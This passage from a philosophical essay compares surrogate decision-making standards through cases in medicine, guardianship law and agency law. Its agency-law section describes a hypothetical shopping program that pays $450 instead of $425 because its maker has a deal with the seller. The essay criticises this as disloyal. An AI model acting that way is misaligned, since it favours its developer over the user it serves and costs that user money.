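If all that matters is whether Ruth's life fits her values, his method is better only if it is more accurate. But two equally accurate methods can treat people very differently. The computer is right about the 80 women who would accept and wrong about all 20 who would refuse. Suppose relatives are right 80% of the time in both groups. They are then right about 64 of the women who would accept and 16 of those who would refuse. The total is still 80, but relatives are right about most of the women with unusual views. Nothing one of those 20 women had said or done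 could have changed the computer's recommendation.

The method matters more directly if the aim is to honour Ruth as an individual, because the computer would recommend the same thing for anyone with her background. If she wakes up and asks why the surgeon operated, "most women like you would have agreed" is a disappointing answer, even though the choice was right.

A predictable choice can still be a person's own. If a woman fully endorses the convictions she got from a churchgoing childhood, a decision based on them is hers even if a survey could have predicted it. But the survey doesn't show whether she endorses them, so her surrogate still has to find out what she thought.

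Evidence about a particular person isn't always evidence of her reasons, either. A model trained on Ruth's emails might base its prediction that she would accept surgery on the similarity between her writing style and that of other people who accept it. A predictor that identified her deeper values, as Earp and colleagues intend theirs to do, would be closer to her son's reasoning, but using her emails doesn't guarantee that it will identify those values. Developers could check whether the prediction changes when they alter what she wrote about hard treatment and stays the same when they alter only her style.

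If Ruth's doctors had evidence of her reasons, they would disrespect her by ignoring it just because the group figure was easier to use. The choice is harder if the figure is much more reliable than her son. Ruth would probably care most about getting the right answer, unless she had said she wanted him to decide anyway.

### When the agent could have asked

Now suppose Ben's phone is working and his friend can perfectly predict his answer to any question, including any second thoughts the question would prompt. The friend knows Ben would say "poker", so he enters Ben in the poker tournament without calling. Ben ends up in the same tournament he would have entered if his friend had asked.

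Ben has still lost something, because the reasons for letting people decide fully apply to him. He might have liked to decide for himself. He would also have been responsible for the entry, which may matter when he has to explain the loss to his sister. Most importantly, the decision was his, and the friend made it for him. Similarly, voting and marrying do more than tell other people what someone wants, so someone who could predict your vote perfectly would have no right to cast it, and a registrar couldn't marry an absent couple just because both would have said yes.

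Small matters are different. A friend fetching Ben's lunch can buy his usual sandwich without calling, since an agent who called about every sandwich would be useless. Ben can decide how often he wants to be consulted, and a friend who stays within those limits is following a real decision. But if Ben has never said, predicting that he wouldn't mind isn't enough, because he still hasn't given permission.

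Real agents also need to ask because they make mistakes. A friend who never calls may not know that Ben gave up poker last month.

### Agency law and software agents

Agency law has rules for agents who can ask the person they act for, called the principal, what they want. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe the American rules using the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law. An agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and both must agree to the arrangement. The agent's authority covers what the principal has said and whatever the agent reasonably understands it to imply.

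In Desai and Riedl's example, a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office about 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant uses a courier that charges $150, though others charge $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the choice was probably within the assistant's authority, given the urgency and the lack of further instructions.

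This differs from substituted judgment, because the assistant's choice can be authorised even if the boss would have picked the $75 service. Correctly predicting the boss's choice may also not be enough. In a variation in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the boss sets a $100 limit, and an assistant who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. Correctly guessing that the boss would have raised the limit doesn't give the assistant permission. The boss can still approve the spending afterwards, but that would be the boss's actual decision rather than the assistant's prediction of it.

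Control also means that the principal can check the agent's work, give new instructions and end the arrangement. According to the *Restatement*, this assumes the principal remains able to do these things throughout. Ordinary agency therefore suits Ben much better than Edith, who can no longer supervise anyone.

Agents also owe a duty of loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit instead of their own. This duty helps guide choices that the instructions don't settle. Suppose a user tells a shopping program to buy something for less than $500. The program finds it for $425 and $450, but buys it for $450 because its maker has a deal with the seller charging that price. This follows the instruction, but a human agent who did the same would have been disloyal. Riedl and Desai think computer scientists have neglected this duty. Lawsuits can deter human agents but not software, so Desai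 and Riedl want developers to include loyalty in the values they train into it. Loyalty doesn't allow an agent to overrule the user for the user's own good, since the agent must also stay within its authority.

A program can ask its user a question almost instantly, but it may make so many decisions that the user would find it unbearable to be asked about all of them. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells a program to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, and asks when and how often the program should seek consent. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping program that spent $31.43, including taxes and fees, on a dozen eggs. A user who asks for eggs presumably has a price limit in mind, but that limit might rise during a bird flu outbreak.

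One sensible rule is for a program to ask when the user's meaning is unclear and a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. Under this rule, it can buy ordinary eggs without asking, but should check before paying several times the usual price. A program with a better model of the user could ask fewer questions, but it still wouldn't be authorised to break a spending limit.

### When an instruction conflicts with interests or values

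Suppose Ben is reachable, has capacity and sends his friend an instruction about the £10,000. The table shows what the friend should do under each standard if that standard were decisive.

| Ben's instruction | Substituted judgment | Best-interest standard | Endorsed judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the tournament | Enter it | Pay off the card | Pay his sister's fees (disputed) |
| Pay his sister's fees | Pay the fees | Pay off the card | Pay the fees |
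| Pay off the card | Pay off the card | Pay off the card | Pay the fees (disputed) |

Under substituted judgment, the friend does as Ben says, because Ben has just shown what he would choose. But if K describes a calmer and better-informed Ben, the friend could overrule the real Ben in favour of an imaginary one. That may be reasonable when deciding for someone unconscious, but it is insulting when the person has just sent a message.

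The best-interest standard allows the friend to disobey whenever that would be better for Ben, even counting his resentment. Endorsed judgment allows disobedience when the instruction conflicts with Ben's values, but Ben may value running his own affairs, even if he makes mistakes. If he cares more about that than about paying the fees tonight, the friend should enter the tournament under endorsed judgment too. If Ben tells the friend to pay off the card, Ben may have reconsidered how much he should do for his sister.

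None of the standards should settle the decision while Ben has capacity and can give instructions. His liberty is a reason to follow his instructions even if they are bad for him or he will regret them. The friend can make sure he has understood, remind Ben about his sister, or refuse to enter the tournament and hand back control of the account. But he shouldn't secretly pay the fees and hope that Ben will thank him. If Ben says only "do something sensible with it", the friend has more freedom, and can use what he knows about Ben's interests and values to work out what Ben meant.

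## Mixed standards

Suppose Ben tells a friend only to "do something sensible" with £10,000. The friend will probably consider what Ben would do, what would be good for him and what he cares about. A mixed standard is a rule for combining such considerations. It can rank them, use one to limit another, give each a weight, or merge them into a single question.

To see how these rules differ, suppose Ben is out of reach again and has left no instruction. His friend scores each option from 0 to 10 on how likely Ben would be to choose it, how good it would be for him, and how fully he endorses it.

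| Option | Likely choice | Welfare | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the tournament | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Pay off the card | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Pay his sister's fees | 2 | 5 | 9 |

### Ranking the standards

Surrogates in medicine usually follow the ranking that American courts use. They follow an advance instruction if there is one, then use substituted judgment, and turn to best interests only when there is too little evidence of what the patient would have chosen. Buchanan and Brock are the best-known defenders of this order, and *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare*, from April 2026, describes it as widely accepted. Under this ranking, Ben's friend goes by what Ben would probably choose and enters the tournament.

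The main defence of the order is that it puts first whatever lets patients shape the decision most directly. A patient who leaves an instruction has already made the decision. Substituted judgment at least starts from the patient's own wishes, while the generic version of best interests may have little to do with them. Brock bases this defence on self-determination, or autonomy. The ranking is also easy to follow. A daughter who knows that her father's written refusal comes first doesn't have to weigh it against six more months of life.

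But it is unclear how much evidence is "too little". Ruth's son might be 60% confident that she would accept the operation. If that is enough to act on, the ranking gives no weight to what the surgeon could tell him about her interests. If it isn't, he has to set his prediction aside except where it also shows what would be good for her. A small change in his confidence can therefore change the basis of the decision.

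A strict ranking also lets a tiny difference on the higher standard outweigh a huge difference on the lower one. If Ben were 51% likely to play poker and 49% likely to pay the fees, his friend would have to enter the tournament, even though paying the fees is far better for Ben and is what he endorses. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. As Moore and colleagues report, Brudney thinks substituted judgment shouldn't have lexical priority.

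Brock's own version is less strict. He thinks surrogates should have less freedom than patients to choose against the patient's interests, because it is often less clear that the patient would want what the surrogate chooses. He adds that the law commonly forbids even a patient-appointed surrogate from seriously damaging the patient's interests without clear evidence of the patient's wishes. A more harmful choice therefore needs stronger evidence that the patient would want it. By that test, a 70% chance that Ben would play may not be enough. This is a sensible change, but it means that welfare matters even when there is still evidence about what Ben would choose.

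In a 2008 review, Berger, DeRenzo and Schwartz found that the usual order leaves out much that patients and families care about and doesn't fit the way many of them prefer to decide. The order also has no separate place for endorsement. Under it, Ben's regret about gambling counts only if it would have changed his choice, or if the friend knows too little about that choice and has to consider Ben's interests instead.

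### One standard with a limit

Whitton and Frolik (2012), in *Surrogate Decision-Making Standards for Guardians*, reviewed the main adult guardianship statutes of the 50 US states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Of the 52 statutes, 28 gave guardians no general standard for their decisions, six mentioned only best interests, and 18 referred in some way to the person's wishes or values, usually alongside best interests. Delaware was among the 28, but it had a rule for medical consent that put the person's best interest ahead of both the guardian's beliefs and the person's own. Under that rule, a guardian could presumably accept a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness.

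The Uniform Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Act of 1997, a model for state laws, required guardians to consider the person's desires and values and "at all times" to act in the person's best interest. Frolik and Whitton (2012), in *The UPC Substituted Judgment/Best Interest Standard for Guardian Decisions*, call this a "dual mandate" and object that it gives no guidance when the two conflict. Early drafts had "otherwise" instead of "at all times", which suggested that guardians should look to the person's wishes first and to best interests only if that failed. Massachusetts, South Dakota, Virginia and West Virginia used the "otherwise" wording. A later official comment on the uniform act also favoured this order, but a guardian who followed the comment could still violate the act's text. A guardian who took "at all times" literally would consider Ben's wish to play poker but would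 still pay off his card.

The act that replaced it in 2017, the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, has a clearer rule. Guardians must make the decision they reasonably believe the person would make if able, unless it would unreasonably harm or endanger the person's welfare or personal or financial interests. In that case, or if they can't work out what the person would decide, they must act in the person's best interest. Kansas was among the places that had adopted the dual mandate. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) recommends a modified version of the new act and describes it as a move from best interests towards substituted judgment.

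Ben's friend could apply a limit like this by ruling out any option that scores below 3 for welfare, which excludes the tournament. If he then takes the likelier of the two remaining options, he pays the fees, which score 2 for likelihood, while the card scores 1. But if he follows the 2017 act and turns to best interests once the likely choice is too harmful, he pays off the card. The outcome therefore depends on both where the limit is set and what the agent does once it rules out the likely choice.

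The fees score only one point higher, and both scores describe what Ben would do with the tournament available. The friend would do better to ask what Ben would do if the organisers cancelled it. Ben has been saying for years that the money is for his sister, so the friend might then become much more confident about the fees.

A limit on harm allows choices that are merely unwise. A guardian can buy a man his daily cigars if he would have bought them himself, without having to show that they are good for him. But people will disagree about which harms are unreasonable. A friend who thinks one more lost evening wouldn't harm Ben much could set the limit at 1 and enter him in the tournament. A limit also brings back the dispute about what is good for people, so two surrogates may disagree about whether a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood exceeds the limit.

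The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which covers agents whom people appoint themselves, has no such exception for harm. It ranks the principal's known reasonable expectations above best interest. The word "reasonable" gives some protection, and so does the word "expectations", because people may expect their agents to behave better than they do themselves. Correctly predicting that Ben would spend £10,000 on poker wouldn't show that he expects his friend to do it for him, and he might be astonished to learn that his friend had.

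### Weighing the standards

England's Mental Capacity Act lists several factors and leaves the decision-maker to weigh them. In *Proxy consent to clinical research participation*, Sim and Wrigley argue more explicitly for weighing. They draw on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several basic duties, that any of them can give way to a weightier one, and that nobody can rank them in advance. On this approach, a surrogate considers the person's wishes, values and welfare together with the benefit to society, and decides which matter most in each case.

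Their example is Arthur Riley, a retired physician with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Researchers want to enrol him in a placebo-controlled trial of a drug for mood and behavioural symptoms. The drug has helped some patients with milder disease, but researchers haven't yet tested it at his stage. Headaches, tiredness and dizziness are fairly likely, and there is a very small risk of heart or liver problems. Arthur used to raise money for a heart charity but never said whether he would take part in research. His sister-in-law has to decide for him.

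Sim and Wrigley think that neither substituted judgment nor best interests gives her a firm answer, because the evidence of what Arthur would choose is slight and the drug may not help him. But they think she can reasonably consent if she combines these weak reasons with society's need for better treatments. A greater risk of side effects, or new evidence about his wishes, could change the answer.

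This is a realistic account of how a thoughtful relative might decide, but society's need is a different kind of reason from the other two. Arthur's medical career and charity work suggest that he cared about helping patients, which gives someone acting on his behalf a reason to care about it too. If his sister-in-law gives society's need more weight than he would have, she is partly acting for other people while he bears the risk. Sim and Wrigley recognise strong, though not absolute, duties to avoid harming or exploiting him.

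Ben's friend can weigh the standards more precisely by multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results:

S = w₁ × likely choice + w₂ × welfare + w₃ × endorsement

The weights add up to 1. The table shows the totals for two sets of weights.

| Weights | Tournament | Card | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 2.7 | 4.3 | **5.3** |
| Likely choice 0.2, welfare 0.6, endorsement 0.2 | 2.0 | **5.8** | 5.2 |

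Equal weights favour the fees, and a heavy weight on welfare favours the card. If likely choice and endorsement share the remaining weight equally, the card comes out ahead only when welfare has more than half of the total. So the friend only has to decide whether Ben's welfare matters more than the other two considerations put together.

That question makes sense only if a point means the same in every column. The three scores for likely choice add up to 10, so the friend may be thinking of them as chances out of ten, but a welfare score isn't a chance of anything. If he had scored welfare out of 30 instead, giving 3, 24 and 15, equal weights would favour the card, even though nothing about Ben had changed. The card would total 29 before dividing by three, against 26 for the fees and 10 for the tournament. So the friend can't choose fair weights until he decides how much welfare is worth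 one point of endorsement, which no instrument measures.

Weighing needs more information than the other rules, because the size of every gap in every column has to be meaningful. A strict ranking uses only the order of the options in the first column, unless there is a tie. A limit also needs a cut-off in the welfare column. Weighing may also count the same fact twice. If the fees score 5 for welfare partly because Ben would be proud of helping his sister, his concern for her raises that score and also raises the endorsement score to 9.

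### Merging the standards into one question

The physician and ethicist Sulmasy proposed the substituted interests model with Snyder in 2010. Under this model, the surrogate considers which option would be best for this particular patient, given the patient's values, relationships, known wishes and real interests. The family shares what it knows about the patient, the doctor explains the medical situation and recommends a treatment, and they decide together.

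In Medical Ethics Advisor's *Surrogate model focuses on substituted interests*, Sulmasy argues that doctors cut the discussion short by immediately asking what the patient would have wanted. Relatives often can't answer that question well, but they know what sort of person the patient is. He also thinks relatives feel abandoned when doctors leave the decision entirely to them. He and Snyder note that families are less satisfied and more distressed when they decide without a recommendation. They accept that their substituted interests model could bring back medical paternalism, and that researchers still need to test whether it serves patients better.

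Ben's friend might well pay the fees under this model, because Ben cares so much about his sister. But the friend would still have to weigh Ben's values against the cost of staying in debt. The single question makes that comparison easier to overlook, because the friend no longer has to write down any weights.

Sulmasy and Snyder think that Phillips and Wendler's endorsed life account differs very little from their own, and that a new name for it will only confuse surrogates. Phillips and Wendler agree that the two accounts will often recommend the same treatment, but think they can differ in two ways. If some things are good for people whatever they value, a patient's interests may conflict with the life the patient endorsed. And if satisfying any desire is good for a person, even a preference the patient disowns can count towards the patient's interests. Phillips and Wendler also give priority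 to an advance instruction, and say that Sulmasy and Snyder treat it only as evidence of the patient's interests.

The disagreement about instructions may be smaller than it looks. Sulmasy and Snyder want patients to state in their instructions whether surrogates should follow them strictly or loosely, and it would be odd to ask for this and then treat a strict instruction as just one more piece of evidence.

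The disagreement about interests depends on what Sulmasy and Snyder mean by "real interests". Suppose Arthur had often said that he would join a trial even if it could only help other people. On the endorsed life account, that is a strong reason to enrol him. Under the substituted interests model, taking part also has to be good for him. If his values always determine what is good for him, the two accounts coincide. If his comfort can sometimes outweigh those values, Phillips and Wendler are right that the accounts differ. The second reading seems more natural, since Sulmasy and Snyder list real interests separately from values.

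### The Mixed Judgment Standard

*A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* (Stout, 2022) proposes that surrogates ask themselves a different merged question, "what would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" Despite its name, the standard combines contributions from two people more than it combines two standards. The patient supplies the values, as under endorsed judgment, and the surrogate reasons from them to a decision.

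Stout's example is Phil, a retired philosopher who cared above all about his family and rational inquiry. Late in life he developed anxiety and panic attacks, and even minor decisions frightened him. A stroke has left him permanently unconscious on a respirator, and his eldest daughter must decide whether to keep it running. Under substituted judgment, she has to choose between the younger Phil, who would probably have turned it off, and the anxious Phil, who would probably have found that decision too daunting and left it running. Under Stout's standard, she imagines caring about the same things as he did, thinks the decision through in her own way, and turns off the respirator.

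Stout mainly argues that other people can know someone's values much better than they can know how that person would reach a decision. Values last longer than passing preferences, matter for their own sake and guide a person's plans, so they show up in years of behaviour. The surrogate also has full access to her own way of making decisions. She needn't choose between earlier and later versions of the patient's state of mind. If his values have changed, she uses the latest ones, since there is no general reason to think values get worse as people approach incapacity. Stout accepts that dementia makes this harder, but thinks it poses an equal problem for substituted judgment.

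The moral justification comes from Watson's distinction between what people value and what moves them to act. When the two agree, people act freely, and Stout thinks they usually act autonomously too. A patient without capacity may still have values but can't turn them into decisions. The surrogate therefore supplies her own motivation and brings it into line with the patient's values. Stout admits that the result isn't strictly the patient's autonomy, and suggests calling it "jointly autonomous" or "dyonomous". He thinks it preserves most of what matters about autonomy, because people want to make their own decisions mainly so they can live by their values.

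Several objections concern whether surrogates can apply Stout's standard. A grieving daughter may reason badly, but Stout replies that grief would also distort her attempt to predict her father's choice, and that hospitals should give surrogates more support. She can keep her own values and needs only enough empathy to take her father's point of view for a while. Critics may also worry that her decision will differ from the one he would have made. Stout answers that surrogates following substituted judgment get about a third of their predictions wrong, and that only a trial could show whether his standard would do worse.

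Another worry is that doctors who know patients' values could start deciding for those who still have capacity. Stout rules this out because a competent patient's own process of deciding is an essential part of autonomy. This is right, but it also shows that an essential part of autonomy is missing when a surrogate decides.

Patients usually endorse several values, which can conflict. Stout argues that Phillips and Wendler's endorsed life account gives a surrogate no guidance about which value should take priority, whereas a surrogate who has taken up the patient's point of view can settle the conflict using the patient's own way of deciding.

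This is also where the standard seems weakest. Suppose Phil's son and daughter agree about everything he valued, but the daughter is cautious and the son is bold. They might choose differently between a safe treatment and a risky one, and each would be following the standard correctly. But if Phil had a settled attitude to risk, neither child should replace it with their own. Nor should they replace his priorities if he clearly put his family before his work. How a person weighs one value against another can be as much a part of him as the values themselves, and Stout's standard should require whoever decides to use the patient's own weighting whenever there is evidence of it.

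Stout's proposal is more attractive when the patient never ranked their values. Ruth never said whether her independence mattered more to her than sparing her son. Her son has to decide somehow, and it is honest to admit that the final judgment is his.

### Can the agent reach any answer?

Each of Ben's three options wins under some rule, even though the nine scores stay the same. A friend deciding for him can therefore pick the rule that gives the result the friend wants and still claim to have followed a standard. A friend who wants to play poker can rank likely choice first, one who hates debt can give welfare a weight of 0.6, and one who is fond of Ben's sister can use equal weights.

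The same thing can happen in court. Frolik considers a guardian who must decide whether to give away some of the ward's property so that the heirs will pay less tax. The guardian should refuse if the aim is to do what is best for society, which would lose the tax, but should make the gift if the aim is to benefit the heirs or to do what a reasonable person in the ward's position would think best. Someone who already wants a particular answer can choose the aim that supports it.

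Ordinary relatives also mix standards, usually without planning to. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, participants tried to imagine what their partner would decide, and some who remained unsure relied on what they would choose for themselves. Participants also considered their partner's best interest and what they themselves wanted for their partner. Mixing standards need not be dishonest, but it makes it hard for anyone, including the surrogate, to tell whose wishes determined the decision.

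A single standard doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation. Under substituted judgment, the friend can imagine Ben on whichever evening supports the decision the friend prefers, and under the best-interest standard he can pick a convenient theory of well-being. But a mixed standard leaves him both choices and also lets him set the weight of each standard, so critics are right to want safeguards.

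The simplest safeguard is to fix the rule before looking at the options. The friend then can't switch from a ranking to weights because he dislikes the result. He can still adjust the scores, for example by raising the tournament's welfare score from 1 to 3 so that it passes the limit, so he should check how easily the answer changes. With equal weights, the fees win by three points before dividing, so changing any one score by two points doesn't change the winner. With a weight of 0.6 on welfare, the card's lead disappears if its welfare score falls from 8 to 7. Nobody can score Ben's welfare that precisely, so the friend shouldn't trust the card's win much.

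He can also write down his reasons in enough detail for Ben's sister to check them, such as "I gave welfare most of the weight because the card company is about to take Ben to court" rather than "I weighed everything up." Written reasons make it harder to invent a justification afterwards, though they won't expose a bias that everyone in the family shares.

For the most serious decisions, someone independent can review the agent's reasoning. The Kansas Judicial Council proposal called for a hearing within 72 hours whenever a guardian proposes to withhold or withdraw life-saving treatment. The person would have a lawyer, and the court would need clear and convincing evidence that the case met the legal conditions. Such a hearing would cost far too much for a decision about a tournament entry. Review also works only if the rule is reasonably definite. The 1997 dual mandate is not, because a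 judge could find support for either side in the same sentence.

### Letting the principal choose the standard

The best reply to the objection may be to let the principal choose the rule beforehand. For example, Sulmasy and Snyder propose that patients state how strictly to follow their instructions. According to Sulmasy, patients also care about who takes part in the decision and how much their own values should count against doctors' advice and their family's interests.

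Ben could write, "If you can't reach me, go by what I've told you I care about, even if you know I'd do something else." His friend would then have a reason to use endorsed judgment that doesn't depend on a theory of surrogate decision-making, namely that Ben actually chose it. Ben could instead write, "Do what I'd do, and let me worry about the consequences." The friend should then either do that or decline the job.

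American law on powers of attorney gives principals some room to do this. Under Utah's version of the uniform act, as reproduced by FindLaw, an agent must follow the principal's known reasonable expectations whatever the document provides, and Whitton lists this duty as mandatory. Many other terms are defaults that the principal can change, such as the rule in the Iowa Legislature's *Iowa Uniform Power of Attorney Act* that two agents may act independently. Ben can't cancel the duty to follow his expectations, but he can set those expectations by writing down how he expects his agent to choose. The agent then knows them and must comply as long as they are reasonable.

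Few people leave such guidance. Sulmasy and Snyder cite figures showing that only 5% to 25% of patients have an advance instruction of any kind, and many of those patients have probably never considered which standard their surrogate should use. A choice of standard can also be too vague to help. "Do what's best for me" doesn't settle whether Ben's sister counts as part of what's best for him, and someone who ticks a box marked "what I would have chosen" may not realise that it covers choices they regret.

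Discussing a few cases with Ben would be more useful. His friend could describe the tournament, the card and the fees, ask what Ben would want him to do, and then change the details. Ben might say that the fees come first unless he is about to lose his flat. That would give his friend a priority and a limit without Ben having to put a number on either. People who have never had capacity, such as Saikewicz, can't have this conversation, so someone else has to choose the rule for them. The case for a fixed rule and outside review is strongest for these people.
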